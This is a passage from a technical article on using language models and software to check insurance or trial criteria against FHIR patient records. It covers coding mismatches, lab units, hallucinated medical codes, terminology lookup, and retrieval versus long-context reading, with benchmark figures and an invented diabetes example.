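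Some codes that researchers include don't establish a diagnosis. A code for missing an appointment at a diabetes clinic names the disease without confirming it, and "dietary advice for diabetes" may have gone to someone with prediabetes. The researchers may have had good reasons to choose different lists, since finding every possible case requires a longer list than finding only definite cases. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how many patients each list would find, but *How well are marginalised groups represented in electronic records?* gives an idea of how much a narrow list can miss. Compared with commonly used lists, its fuller lists improved data capture by 76.6% for learning disability and 68.9% for severe mental illness.

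Patients can wrongly fail criterion A if its set of codes is too narrow, and wrongly pass if the set is too wide. The effects are reversed for criterion D, which requires that the patient has never had medullary thyroid carcinoma. Someone who had the cancer could pass if the set is too narrow, while people who never had it themselves might fail if the set is wide enough to include codes for family history.

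### The HbA1c result under a local code

Suppose the physician requests the diabetes drug on December 5, 2026. The two HbA1c results look like this, with an invented local code:

```
2026-05-19 | LOINC 4548-4 | Hemoglobin A1c | 7.1%
2026-10-06 | local GHB-2  | Glycated Hgb   | 7.9%
```

A program that checks criterion B might send this query, which asks for results from the last 90 days:

`Observation?patient=pat-1&code=http://loinc.org|4548-4&date=ge2026-09-06`

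The query returns nothing, because the only recent result has the local code, so the evidence looks insufficient. Without the date limit, the query returns the 7.1% result from May. A program that takes the latest value it finds would then decide that the patient is below the 7.5% threshold, and the record would appear to refute B. In fact, the patient meets the criterion on the day of the request.

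An agent made the same mistake on FHIR-AgentBench. It had to find when a patient's respiratory rate was first below 23 breaths a minute that day. It searched for LOINC code 9279-1, found nothing and answered that there was no such observation. The hospital's data used the local code 220210 for respiratory rate, and Lee and colleagues found a reading of 21 at two in the morning. The agent had used the correct LOINC code, so a better memory for codes would not have helped.

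A FHIR Observation can hold several codes for one test, so a hospital can add the LOINC code alongside its own, but someone has to add the codes and keep them current. *LOINC implementation approaches in academic medical research centers* reports on 19 US centers, nearly half of which had no specific budget for LOINC updates. Some tests are also hard to map. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026), in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, report that researchers in earlier studies could not assign a LOINC code to between 6% and 19% of laboratory tests because the information was incomplete or wrong.

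An agent can avoid the error by first listing every code and display name in the patient's Observations and then deciding which of them mean HbA1c. In the respiratory case, the words "Respiratory Rate" were next to the local code. Searching by name alone is also unsafe. Lee and colleagues found that agents got wrong or incomplete laboratory results when they filtered on the displayed text and ignored the code.

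### Units and reference ranges

Once a program has found the right result, it has to compare the number with the threshold. The policy gives HbA1c as a percentage, but laboratories in many countries report it in millimoles per mole. The standard conversion is

$$\text{HbA1c (\%)} = 0.0915 \times \text{HbA1c (mmol/mol)} + 2.15$$

The patient's 7.9% is about 63 mmol/mol. A program that ignored the unit and compared 63 with 7.5 would give the right answer by luck, but it would also pass a healthy person with a result of 35 mmol/mol, or 5.4%. Rounding can also change the answer near the threshold. A result of 58 mmol/mol converts to 7.46%, which passes only if the program rounds it to one decimal place before comparing.

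Laboratory results often have missing or unexpected units. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson checked 6.34 billion results from cancer patients and found that 73.1% had the expected unit for their LOINC code. About 7% had no unit. Some of the others probably used a different notation for the same unit, since the check accepted only one preferred unit per test.

An unexpected unit can have more than one explanation. A glucose result in grams per deciliter instead of milligrams may need to be multiplied by 1,000, or someone may have left out the "m". Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson's program picks the explanation that gives a plausible value, which for glucose means 40 to 400 mg/dL, so it would turn both "0.12 g/dL" and "120 g/dL" into 120 mg/dL. After these corrections, 99.7% of results had the expected unit. That figure doesn't show how many corrections were right, because the corrections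 and the check relied on the same table. The program keeps the original value and unit with each corrected result, so a reviewer can check a correction when the outcome of a case depends on it.

Laboratories usually also report a reference range, the interval they expect in healthy people, and flag results outside it. These flags can't replace the threshold in a criterion. Most laboratories would flag an HbA1c of 7.1% as high, but it is too low to meet the policy's criterion.

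Some criteria do depend on the laboratory's reference range. Clinical trials often exclude people whose ALT, a liver enzyme, is more than three times the upper limit of normal. An ALT of 130 is above that cutoff if the laboratory's upper limit is 40 but below it if the upper limit is 55, so the program has to use the range that came with the result.

### Writing codes from memory

Early models were bad at writing the codes needed for a search from memory, a task developers may be tempted to give them. In *NEJM AI* (2024), Soroush and colleagues gave models the descriptions of diagnosis and procedure codes and asked for the codes. They used more than 27,000 codes from a year of routine care, according to Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024). GPT-4 did best, but it gave the exact code for only 33.9% of the ICD-10-CM descriptions and 45.9% of the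 older ICD-9-CM descriptions.

*AI integration in nephrology* cites those figures but reports that, in its own test, ChatGPT 4.0 was 99% accurate on ICD-10 codes for kidney conditions. The two findings are compatible if the kidney test used mostly common codes, because Soroush and colleagues found that models did better on frequently used codes.

The models' wrong answers were often close. In *Automated Translation of Chronic Disease Diagnosis Codes*, GPT-4 translated 1,272 codes from the Canadian version of ICD-10 to ICD-9-CM. With the best prompt, 48.6% of its answers were exactly right, but 84.3% had the right first three digits, which identify the disease without its details.

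An identifier is harder for a model to recall than a concept because the model cannot infer it. A disease appears in many texts and many wordings, and a model can often work out an unfamiliar term from its parts or context. Nothing in the number 44054006 suggests diabetes, and changing any one digit makes it invalid. A model can produce the number only if it appeared next to the name often enough in training for the model to memorize the pair.

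*Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested this explanation on the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of signs and symptoms. GPT-4o gave the right identifier for 8.8% of the vocabulary's 18,988 terms. In PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, a term appeared about 31,000 times on average, and its identifier about once. GPT-4o was right for 0.3% of the terms that nobody had used to annotate a disease. These are correlations, but the same pattern appeared with a second vocabulary and a second model.

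Newer models still invent codes. In November, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, marked phrases in hospital discharge summaries and asked three models for the SNOMED CT code of each:

| Model | Right code | Code not in the US edition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 19% |
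| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 14% |

Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing tool, which produced many of the reference labels. The models may therefore be more accurate than the middle column shows. The last column doesn't depend on the labels, only on whether each code is in the US edition.

A simple program could catch most of the invented codes. The last digit of a SNOMED CT identifier is a check digit, calculated from the others, and in most of the tests it was wrong in more than 99% of the invented codes. Retired codes, which made up about 4% of the different codes the models produced from memory, are harder to spot because they were once valid. Some other codes came from regional or private extensions of SNOMED CT, such as those of Britain's National Health Service and the US health care company Kaiser Permanente. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with a LOINC code instead.

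Abbreviations for routine blood tests, such as MCV and RDW, caused the most invented codes. The same problem could affect criteria like B, which depend on laboratory tests that clinicians usually abbreviate.

### Looking codes up

A terminology service is software that searches a code system by description, checks whether a code exists and returns the code's place in the hierarchy. Anthropic's *ICD-10 Codes* connector, for example, gives Claude these functions for US diagnosis and procedure codes. The model can then choose the right code from a list, which is usually much easier than recalling it.

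Several studies have measured the difference. Wu, Huang and colleagues matched the names of common laboratory tests to LOINC codes (*Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability*, 2026). Sarvari, Al-fagih and colleagues tried to reproduce the ICD-10 codes that a hospital had billed for 958 stays (*Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, 2025). Mukherjee and colleagues used GPT-4o to build value sets.

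| Task | Model | Measure | From memory | With lookup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOINC code, English test names | GPT-4o | Accuracy | 21% | 84% | Wu and colleagues |
| LOINC code, Chinese test names | GPT-4o | Accuracy | 26% | 45% | Wu and colleagues |
| Value sets of up to 50 codes | GPT-4o | F1 | 9% | 29% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| ICD-10 codes for a hospital stay | GPT-4.1 | Recall | 18% | 21% | Sarvari and colleagues |

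Lookup helped least with hospital stays, partly because the model didn't choose among the candidate codes. It listed diagnoses, and a search attached the ten nearest codes to each. Both versions proposed about 140 codes per stay, but the hospital had billed nine on average. Later results on whole stays are also modest. In *LearnActCoder* (2026), GPT-5 scored between 38% and 49% on ICD-10 coding of 500 cases, depending on the measure. Shorter records seem easier. In a follow-up to the *NEJM AI* study, researchers had a model describe the diagnosis in plain language and then pick a code from similar past cases. Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* reports that the model did as well as humans or better on 500 emergency visits.

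Checking a criterion is closer to the LOINC task, since the reviewer starts with one concept. Wu and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 88% on Chinese names and 89% on English ones by adding translation, background searches and a check that each code exists. But they limited the candidates to 1,487 codes for commonly ordered tests. When they searched all 104,054 LOINC codes, the accuracy of another model, DeepSeek-V3, fell from 90% to about 40%.

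Some of the errors behind that fall may be harmless. LOINC has many near-duplicates, such as the same test in serum and in plasma, and the two people who labeled the reference answers chose the same code only 63.4% of the time. Confusing two such codes often wouldn't matter for criterion B, because the value set should include every code for an HbA1c test that the policy accepts.

Value sets are harder because the model has to find all the codes for a concept. When GPT-4o listed codes from memory, it did worst on drugs, with an F1 of 0.3%, which is too low for a developer to rely on it for the RxNorm codes for metformin products, for example. Mukherjee (2026), in *RASC+*, later gave GPT-5 an average of 791 candidate codes per set, and it reached a precision of 63%, a recall of 61% and an F1 of 55%. The search that supplied the candidates had found only 73% of the right codes, so the model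 couldn't choose the rest. Mukherjee didn't test GPT-5 without candidates, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer model.

Such scores also depend on whose value set is the reference. Kelly and colleagues' figures imply that their longest type 2 diabetes list contains all 102 codes in the shortest. A model that returned exactly the shortest list would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 16% and an F1 of 27% when scored against the longest. A low score may therefore reflect a different definition of the disease rather than an error.

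Lookup can confirm that a code is real, but the model can still choose the wrong one. When Born and colleagues had the models choose from search results, GPT-5.2 invented no codes and each Claude model invented one. It is unclear whether accuracy improved, because for Claude Opus 4.6, overlap with the reference labels rose from 9% to 15% but F1 fell from 61% to 23%. The search returned only five candidates per phrase and ignored the surrounding text, so it probably often failed on abbreviations.

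*Synthetic Hospital* describes a stricter division of labor between the model and the software. The software discards any SNOMED CT number the model proposes. It accepts a proposed ICD-10 code if the official table lists it as billable, and otherwise searches for a code by diagnosis name. An insurer can go further by having an expert approve each value set before use and check it again when the code system adds or retires codes.

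### When a correct code is weak evidence

A code can be valid and belong to the right value set but still prove little about the patient. Hospitals assign many ICD-10 codes to get paid. In Germany, for instance, billing coders aim to combine codes in the way that brings the best payment, according to *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation*, and other staff code the same tumors separately for medical documentation.

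Under US coding rules, hospital coders also generally record a diagnosis as established if it is still "probable" or "suspected" when an inpatient is discharged. The rules for outpatient visits forbid this, so the same code can be stronger evidence from a clinic than from a hospital stay. Another US rule, which directly affects criterion A, is to use the type 2 codes when a clinician writes "diabetes" without giving the type. An E11 code may therefore show only that the patient has some form of diabetes.

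Coders make mistakes too. Sarvari and colleagues cite an average coding accuracy of around 80%, with 83% for the United Kingdom and 89% for Scotland. These figures cover all diagnoses together, and accuracy for any one disease can be much higher or lower. To judge an E11 code, an insurer would need a validation study, in which clinicians review charts and compare them with the codes. Two results matter:

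- Positive predictive value is the share of patients with the code who have the disease.
- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who have the code.

Suppose 100 patients in a clinic have type 2 diabetes. The clinic's records show an E11 code for 90 patients, 80 of whom have the disease. The code's positive predictive value is 80/90, or 89%, and its sensitivity is 80/100, or 80%. A program that relied on the code alone would wrongly pass 10 patients on criterion A and wrongly fail 20.

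Errors in billing codes also affect research on models. Sarvari and colleagues used billed codes as the correct answers, so a model that found a real diagnosis the hospital hadn't billed for would get no credit for it.

Kelly and colleagues note that combining codes with medications and test results can identify patients more reliably. In the invented chart, an HbA1c of 7.9% supports a diagnosis of diabetes but doesn't show which type. The metformin order points toward type 2, though physicians also prescribe metformin for other conditions, such as polycystic ovary syndrome. If the policy requires proof of the type, the reviewer will probably have to look for it in the notes.

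## Finding the few entries that bear on one criterion

If the codes don't specify the type of diabetes, the answer may be in one sentence of an old clinic note. Answering most FHIR-AgentBench questions takes at most two of a patient's roughly 9,000 resources. Notes can be just as hard to search. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs*, Myers, Dligach and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that nearly one in five emergency patients arrives with a chart of more than 200,000 words, about the length of *Moby Dick*.

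### The base-rate problem

Suppose a chart has 9,000 entries, two of which bear on a criterion. Even a filter that keeps both and wrongly keeps only 1% of the others will pass the model about 90 irrelevant entries along with the two relevant ones, so its precision is about 2%.

In general, let *N* be the number of entries, *r* the number of relevant ones, *s* the share of relevant entries that the filter keeps (its recall) and *f* the share of irrelevant entries that it wrongly keeps. Then

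$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,r}{s\,r + f\,(N - r)}$$

With *r* = 2 and *N* = 9,000, even a tiny *f* dominates the result. The table assumes that the filter keeps both relevant entries and that each entry takes about 330 tokens, the average in FHIR-AgentBench.

| Irrelevant entries wrongly kept | Entries returned | Precision | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 9,000 | 0.02% | 3,000,000 |
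| 5% | 452 | 0.4% | 150,000 |
| 1% | 92 | 2% | 31,000 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 18% | 4,000 |

Current models can easily read 31,000 tokens, so a precision of 2% matters less than what the 90 irrelevant entries are. Potassium results do little harm when the question is about HbA1c, but a filter tends to wrongly keep entries that resemble the relevant ones, such as an HbA1c result from three years ago.

Missing a relevant entry does more damage than keeping an irrelevant one, since the missing entry could be the note that the patient stopped metformin. If a criterion depends on two entries and a filter keeps each relevant entry 90% of the time, independently, it keeps both only 81% of the time. Developers should therefore usually set a filter to keep more entries, even if some are irrelevant.

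### Four ways to select entries

| Method | What it needs in advance | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered FHIR search | The resource type, codes, dates and status | It returns nothing, because the fact is under another code or in a note |
| Generated query that computes the answer | All of that, plus the exact fields and the right operation, such as "count" or "latest" | It runs without an error and returns a wrong value |
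| Similarity search over passages of notes | A description of the fact in words, and the number of passages to return | It returns passages on the right topic but misses the one that changes the answer |
| Giving the model the whole record | Only that the record fits in the context window | The record doesn't fit, or the model overlooks an entry |

In a filtered FHIR search, the server selects the entries. If the filters are right, it returns every matching resource, so a program can reliably count them or pick the latest. But each filter can easily exclude a relevant entry, as the earlier examples of local codes and missing drug names show. The usual filters also work on coded fields, so they can't find a fact that a clinician recorded only in a note.

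Even a complete structured list may not answer the question. Myers and colleagues took the antibiotics in a hospital's medication administration record, its log of doses given, and compared them with lists that infection specialists had written by hand. The specialists listed only the drugs used against the patient's main infection. The researchers scored the dates for each drug with the Jaccard index, where *A* is the set of days in the log and *B* the set of days on the specialist's list:

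$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the log has ten days of a drug and the specialist listed six of them, the index is 0.6. A drug that appears on only one list scores 0. The average was 0.465, partly because the log included antibiotics for other conditions. To identify those, a reviewer needs to know why the patient received each drug, which is usually in the notes.

A generated query goes a step further than a filtered search and computes the answer. FHIRPath, a query language from HL7, can do this on FHIR data. For criterion B, a simplified query might be:

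```
Bundle.entry.resource.where(
    resourceType = 'Observation'
    and code.coding.where(code = '4548-4' or code = 'GHB-2').exists()
    and effectiveDateTime.toDateTime() >= @2026-09-06
).sort(effectiveDateTime).last().valueQuantity.value
```

The query selects the Observations, keeps those with either HbA1c code, drops anything older than 90 days, sorts the rest by date and reads the value of the last one. On the invented chart, it returns 7.9. The model writes the query without reading the record, so its size doesn't matter. But the query works only because someone had already found the local code GHB-2.

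Similarity search needs no codes. As in the search of NICE guidelines, software cuts the text into passages and compares their embeddings with the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, where **q** and **p** are the embeddings of the question and the passage:

$$\text{sim}(q, p) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{p}}{\lVert \mathbf{q} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{p} \rVert}$$

The model then receives the *k* passages with the highest scores. This can find "sugars creeping up again" in answer to a question about diabetes control, but it handles rare names and exact numbers less well, so many systems add a keyword search. AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, merged the two rankings with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

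$$\text{RRF}(p) = \sum_{s} \frac{1}{c + \text{rank}_s(p)}$$

The sum runs over the two searches, and *c* is a constant, often 60. A passage that comes fifth in both searches scores 2/65, or 0.031. One that comes first in the keyword search and thirtieth in the similarity search scores 1/61 + 1/90, or 0.028, so it ranks lower. The formula favors passages that rank fairly high in both searches.

Another variant searches for clinical entities, such as drugs and diseases, instead of comparing whole passages. *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction* (Lopez, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method. For metformin, such a system would look for the drug's name, brand names and common abbreviations, and return the text around each mention. Like a value set, the list of terms can be incomplete. A note that the patient "stopped the diabetes pills"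 contains none of these terms. According to *Beyond Long Context* (2025), earlier systems that matched concepts from medical vocabularies often lost the context that connects one part of a long record to another.

Giving the model the whole record avoids deciding in advance which entries are relevant. The model may still miss a relevant entry, because language models have tended to use information in the middle of a long input less well than information near the beginning or end.

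### FHIRPath-QA: fetching the data or writing a query

*FHIRPath-QA*, from February 2026, compares two of these methods on the records of 100 real hospital patients. The researchers wrote 61 question templates with matching FHIRPath queries and had GPT-4o reword the questions as a clinician or a patient might ask them. This produced 2,095 questions with checked answers and 12,200 pairs of questions and queries for training.

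In the retrieval method, the model chose which resources to fetch and then read them in a single pass, like the simplest agents in FHIR-AgentBench. In the query method, it wrote a FHIRPath query, and ordinary software ran the query on the patient's full record. With o4-mini, retrieval used an average of about 630,000 tokens per question, 391 times the query method's 1,609. The retrieval average is raised by a few very large records and includes requests that were too large to run. The difference is probably smaller for a typical patient, but writing a query takes the same number of tokens however long the record is.

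These are the results for questions in a clinician's wording:

| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Failed to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Retrieval | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| o4-mini | Query | 35% | 56% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Retrieval | 42% | 41% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Query | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| GPT-4o mini | Retrieval | 24% | 30% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | Query | 25% | 73% | 2% |

Without extra training, the highest score was 42%, from GPT-4.1 mini using retrieval. That model can read about a million tokens at once, so it exceeded its input limit least often. The query method's best score was 38%, from o4-mini on questions in a patient's wording.

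The researchers present the lower failure rate of queries as an advantage, but this is doubtful for criterion checking. When o4-mini used queries instead of retrieval, its failures fell by 27 percentage points, but its wrong answers (the "wrong" column) rose by 25. Retrieval failed when the data didn't fit in the context window, and queries failed when their syntax was invalid. Both failures are obvious, so a system can pass the case to a person, but a query that runs and returns the wrong value gives no sign of an error.

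Among the questions that ran, every model was more accurate with retrieval than with queries. For o4-mini, accuracy was 51% with retrieval and 39% with queries. This comparison slightly favors retrieval, because the questions it dropped were about the longest records, which may also be the hardest.

### Training a model to write the queries

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, greatly improved the query method. The paper reports that GPT-4o mini improved from 27% to 79%, but its detailed results show 73% for clinician wording and 66% for patient wording. Invalid queries almost disappeared for clinician wording. After training, GPT-4.1 mini also scored 73% and 66%, well above any retrieval result.

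The test questions were new wordings of templates that the models had seen in training, sometimes about the same patients. Two further tests are more informative about how the method would do on an unfamiliar criterion:

- For four templates that the researchers had kept out of training, which used familiar resource types in new combinations, every fine-tuned model did better than its original version.
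- For five templates that needed resource types absent from the training data (Location and MedicationAdministration), fine-tuning made the models worse.

The second result matters for C1 because an insurer that wants proof a patient took a drug may need MedicationAdministration resources. A model trained only on orders could be worse at finding this proof than one with no special training. Developers should check that their training examples cover every resource type in the policies they plan to automate.

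Increasing the training data from 10 patients to 100 raised GPT-4o mini's score on clinician wording only from 70% to 73%. The researchers expect further gains from a larger dataset, but given how small this gain was, a wider range of questions and resource types would probably help more.

For some fine-tuned models, up to 30% of the errors were queries with only the date wrong. One question was when a clinician had last prescribed an intravenous drug "until last year", and the current date was September 2, 2137 (the dataset shifts dates to protect privacy). The correct query covered orders through the end of 2136 and found one from that December. The model's query was the same but ran through the end of 2137, so it returned an order from the day of the question. A conventional program can avoid this error by calculating the start and end dates and inserting them into the query.

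Other errors came from ambiguous wording. One question asked how many times a patient "took" potassium chloride. The model counted prescriptions and answered 0, while the reference query counted doses given in the hospital and returned 1. Another question asked how often a patient was "given" a drug that lowers potassium. The model counted doses and answered 0, while the reference query counted prescriptions and returned 4. The model's reading seems at least as natural in the second case, so some of the answers marked wrong are debatable.

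Newer models have since replaced all those in the study and probably write better FHIRPath without training. The study also covers only structured data, and the researchers chose questions that each patient's record could answer, so it provides little evidence about missing facts.

### Questions that a similarity ranking can't answer

Many criteria depend on time. Suppose the patient's clinic notes also mention HbA1c, and a system searches them for "most recent HbA1c". The passages and scores here are invented:

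| Date of note | Passage | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-03-11 | "Most recent HbA1c is 8.4%, discussed diet." | 0.88 |
| 2026-05-20 | "Latest HbA1c 7.1%, much improved." | 0.85 |
| 2026-10-07 | "A1c back up to 7.9." | 0.70 |

The oldest passage ranks first because its wording is closest to the question. A system that returns only the top two passages leaves out the October result. Even a model that takes both dates into account will then report 7.1%, so the patient wrongly fails criterion B.

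Better embeddings would not fix this completely. A similarity score depends on the question and one passage, but whether a passage is the most recent depends on all the others. The same difficulty affects other common wordings:

| Wording | What the reviewer must establish | Why the top passages may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| "Most recent" | No relevant entry has a later date | A later entry may rank too low to be included |
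| "Ever" | At least one entry shows that it happened | One good passage settles it, but a failure to find one does not |
| "For 90 days" | When it started, when it ended and whether there were gaps | Every passage may be about the start |
| "Never" | No entry anywhere shows that it happened | The search returns *k* passages even if none is relevant, and the model can't see the rest |

Repetition makes this worse. Clinicians often copy text from one note to the next, so "continues metformin 500 mg" may appear in forty notes. If *k* is 20, copies of that sentence could fill all 20 places and exclude the one note recording that the patient stopped taking metformin.

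Similarity search is still useful for finding passages on the right topic, as long as the dates are handled separately. A program can collect many more passages than the model needs, remove duplicates, drop those outside the time window and put the rest in date order. AlMannaa and colleagues sorted their retrieved passages by date for this reason.

### Retrieval compared with long inputs

The most useful comparison on real records is the one by Myers and colleagues. They used notes from a US hospital system and set three tasks, each with 200 hospital stays of at least a week:

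- list the scans the patient had, with dates;
- list the antibiotics used against the main infection, with start and end dates;
- list the diagnoses that mattered most during the stay.

The average stay had between 74,000 and 108,000 tokens of notes, depending on the task. For retrieval, the researchers cut the notes into overlapping passages of 128 tokens and gave the model the 20, 40 or 60 passages most similar to a simple query, such as "What antibiotics is the patient taking?" For comparison, they gave it the most recent notes, up to a limit that ranged from 3,000 to 128,000 tokens. The highest limit was enough to include all the notes from an average stay.

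These are the results for o4-mini. For the scan scores, a scan is correct if its type is right and its date is within a day.

| Input | Scans (F1) | Antibiotic names (F1) | Antibiotic dates (Jaccard) | Diagnoses (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 retrieved passages, about 8,000 tokens | 73% | 80% | 0.59 | 40% |
| Recent notes, up to 8,000 tokens | 22% | 67% | 0.55 | 41% |
| Recent notes, up to 64,000 tokens | 68% | 76% | 0.66 | 42% |
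| Recent notes, up to 128,000 tokens | 77% | 78% | 0.61 | 41% |

With the same number of tokens, retrieval found far more scans than the recent notes did, because scans happen throughout a stay. Retrieval scored within four points of the longest input while using a fraction of the text. For diagnoses, the choice of input made almost no difference. Myers and colleagues suspect that the scoring limited every method, since physicians disagree about which diagnoses matter most.

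The antibiotic columns are closest to criterion C1. Retrieval was best at naming the drugs but worse than either long input at dating the treatment. The other two models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, show the same pattern when retrieval is compared with each model's best long input, though their gaps in the dates were small. This would be expected if a few passages are enough to show that a patient received a drug but not when the treatment began and ended.

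Retrieving 20 passages left out useful information for 32% of the antibiotics on the specialists' lists. For 22% of the antibiotics the researchers analyzed, the notes themselves lacked some of the information needed to name and date the drug, most often because the patient had come from another hospital. Better retrieval or a longer context window cannot recover information that is missing from the notes.

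AlMannaa and colleagues tested the two approaches on notes from MIMIC, a large public collection of de-identified hospital records. On multiple-choice questions that required information from several discharge summaries, with histories of more than 8,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B scored 90% when given all the notes and between 78% and 81% when given 5 to 15 retrieved passages. The score rose to 92% when the system used the passages to choose notes and then supplied each chosen note in full. This is a sensible compromise for criterion checking, because a sentence about metformin often makes sense only with the paragraph around it.

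They also sorted 185 of the long-history questions by type and compared the written answers. On questions about specific facts, the full notes and retrieval each did better 45% of the time. On questions about change over time, the full notes did better on 54% (22 questions) and retrieval on 37% (15 questions). With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance, but it is in the same direction as the result for antibiotic dates.

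### Whether larger context windows have changed the result

Part of retrieval's early advantage came from context windows that were too small. Results in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) show this, although the paper's own conclusion is different. The study gave small open models either a patient's full history or 7,000 tokens of retrieved passages and extracted facts. Qwen3-8B, whose 32,000-token window cut off many histories, answered 57% of the answerable questions correctly with the full history and 66% with retrieval. The gap was only about two points for GLM-4-9B and Llama 3.2 3B, which have 128,000-token windows.

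Akinrele and colleagues conclude that careful selection can matter more than the amount of history. Their results support this more clearly when retrieval is compared with another common shortcut, keeping only the latest part of the record. With that method, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 84% when the evidence was in the last few hospital visits to 36% when it was more than 20 visits back. With retrieval, accuracy on the distant evidence was 61%.

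Stronger models seem to make better use of the full history. Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *ClinTraceBench*, tested eight ways of presenting a history to four models, using 6,271 questions about 385 patients. Here are some of the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the four:

| What the model received | All questions | Finding a lab value | Recalling a treatment | Judging a trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
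| Full history | 70% | 84% | 95% | 47% |
| Five retrieved visits | 66% | 79% | 93% | 43% |
| Table of each visit's data | 60% | 92% | 69% | 41% |
| 500-token summary | 46% | 36% | 45% | 34% |

The full history was best overall for every model, usually by a few points. The table was better for laboratory values, so a system that checks criterion B should probably extract the HbA1c results into a table first. Summaries did badly because whoever writes one has to guess which facts will matter for later questions. A similar risk applies to the system in *FHIR-RAG-MEDS* (Kabak, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues, 2025), which condenses a patient's FHIR data into a summary and searches guidelines with that summary, so any fact it omits can't influence the search.

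A model can fail to combine information from different parts of a patient's record even when the whole record fits in its context window. In *MedLoCoMo* (2026), patient histories averaged about 75,000 tokens and reached about 157,000, well within GPT-5.1's 400,000-token window. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 88% of answerable questions that depended on one hospital admission but only 40% of those that depended on several. A criterion such as "90 days of metformin" can easily depend on several admissions.

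*MedLoCoMo* and *ClinTraceBench* both use conversations that language models generated from MIMIC records, and Akinrele and colleagues took their questions from *MedLoCoMo*. These conversations are tidier than real charts, so the scores are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting accuracy in a hospital.

*LongMedBench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned MIMIC records into timelines for 335 patients, averaging about 20 hospital visits per patient and 45 events per visit. Retrieval and memory systems helped models find facts in these timelines, but decisions about care depended much more on the information in the model's immediate context. The models used explicit dates well but had trouble working out times that the record only implied. Checking a criterion mostly means finding facts, so retrieval should help more with that than with choosing a treatment.

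With larger context windows, reading the whole chart, when it fits, is now about as accurate as retrieval, and often slightly better, especially when the answer depends on dates. Full FHIR records still require selecting entries. An average FHIR-AgentBench record is about three times as long as a million-token window, and GPT-4.1 mini exceeded its context window on 17% of the clinician-worded questions in *FHIRPath-QA* even though it fetched only part of each record. None of these comparisons includes the leading models of late 2026, which may be better at using long inputs.

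### Checking many criteria at once

Checking one patient against all the criteria of a large cancer trial can take almost an hour, according to *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs* (2024). The study tested GPT-4, since superseded, on a public set of patient notes and looked for prompts that balance accuracy and cost. One of its two designs puts the patient's notes directly into the prompt.

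Whether retrieval saves money depends on how many criteria share a prompt. Take a chart of 75,000 tokens, about the average for two of the tasks set by Myers and colleagues, and a trial with 20 criteria:

| Approach | Tokens of patient data |
|---|---|
| Read the whole chart separately for each criterion | 1,500,000 |
| Retrieve 8,000 tokens for each criterion | 160,000 |
| Read the whole chart once, with all 20 criteria in the prompt | 75,000 |

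Retrieval is much cheaper than rereading the chart 20 times, but it costs twice as much as reading it once. With these numbers, a single reading becomes the cheapest option at ten criteria. However, a model may judge each criterion less carefully when it has 20 to consider. Many providers also charge less for text that repeats from one prompt to the next, so separate readings cost less than the table shows.

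The cost per question is already low for short histories. Running all 6,271 *ClinTraceBench* questions with full histories cost Wang and colleagues $106 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, or about 1.7 cents each. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $26 and scored about a point higher overall. At those prices, an insurer reviewing a single expensive drug has little reason to risk losing an entry to save tokens, though a hospital screening every patient for dozens of trials has more.

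### Selecting entries for the diabetes policy

The four methods have different weaknesses, so a system can combine them. For the invented policy, it could work like this:

| Criterion | How to select the entries | What the system finds |
|---|---|---|
| A: type 2 diabetes | Search diagnoses with an approved value set, then search the notes for "type 2", "T2DM" and similar terms | A diabetes diagnosis, which may not specify the type |
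| B: recent HbA1c | List every test name and code in the record, choose those that mean HbA1c, fetch all their results, and let a program apply the 90-day window | 7.9% from 60 days ago |
| C1: metformin | Fetch all drug orders and follow their links, then collect every mention of metformin in the notes and sort everything by date | An active order and a later note that the patient stopped |
| C2: eGFR | Fetch every eGFR result, whatever its date | None from the past year |
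| D: medullary thyroid carcinoma | Search diagnoses, family history and notes with broad lists of codes and terms | Nothing |

The searches start broad, and a program applies the date limits afterward, so a reviewer can see which entries the time window excluded. For C1, the system keeps every mention of metformin instead of only the top few results, because the note about stopping it is the one most likely to change the decision. The invented chart is small enough for a model to read in full as a second check. For D, the searches return nothing, and the system has to decide whether that means the patient never had the cancer.

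## Missing data and claims of absence

In the invented chart, the searches for thyroid cancer and for a recent eGFR both return nothing. Entries can be missing for reasons unrelated to the patient's health, so an empty result doesn't show that the patient never had the cancer or that the kidneys work well.

### Why an entry may be missing

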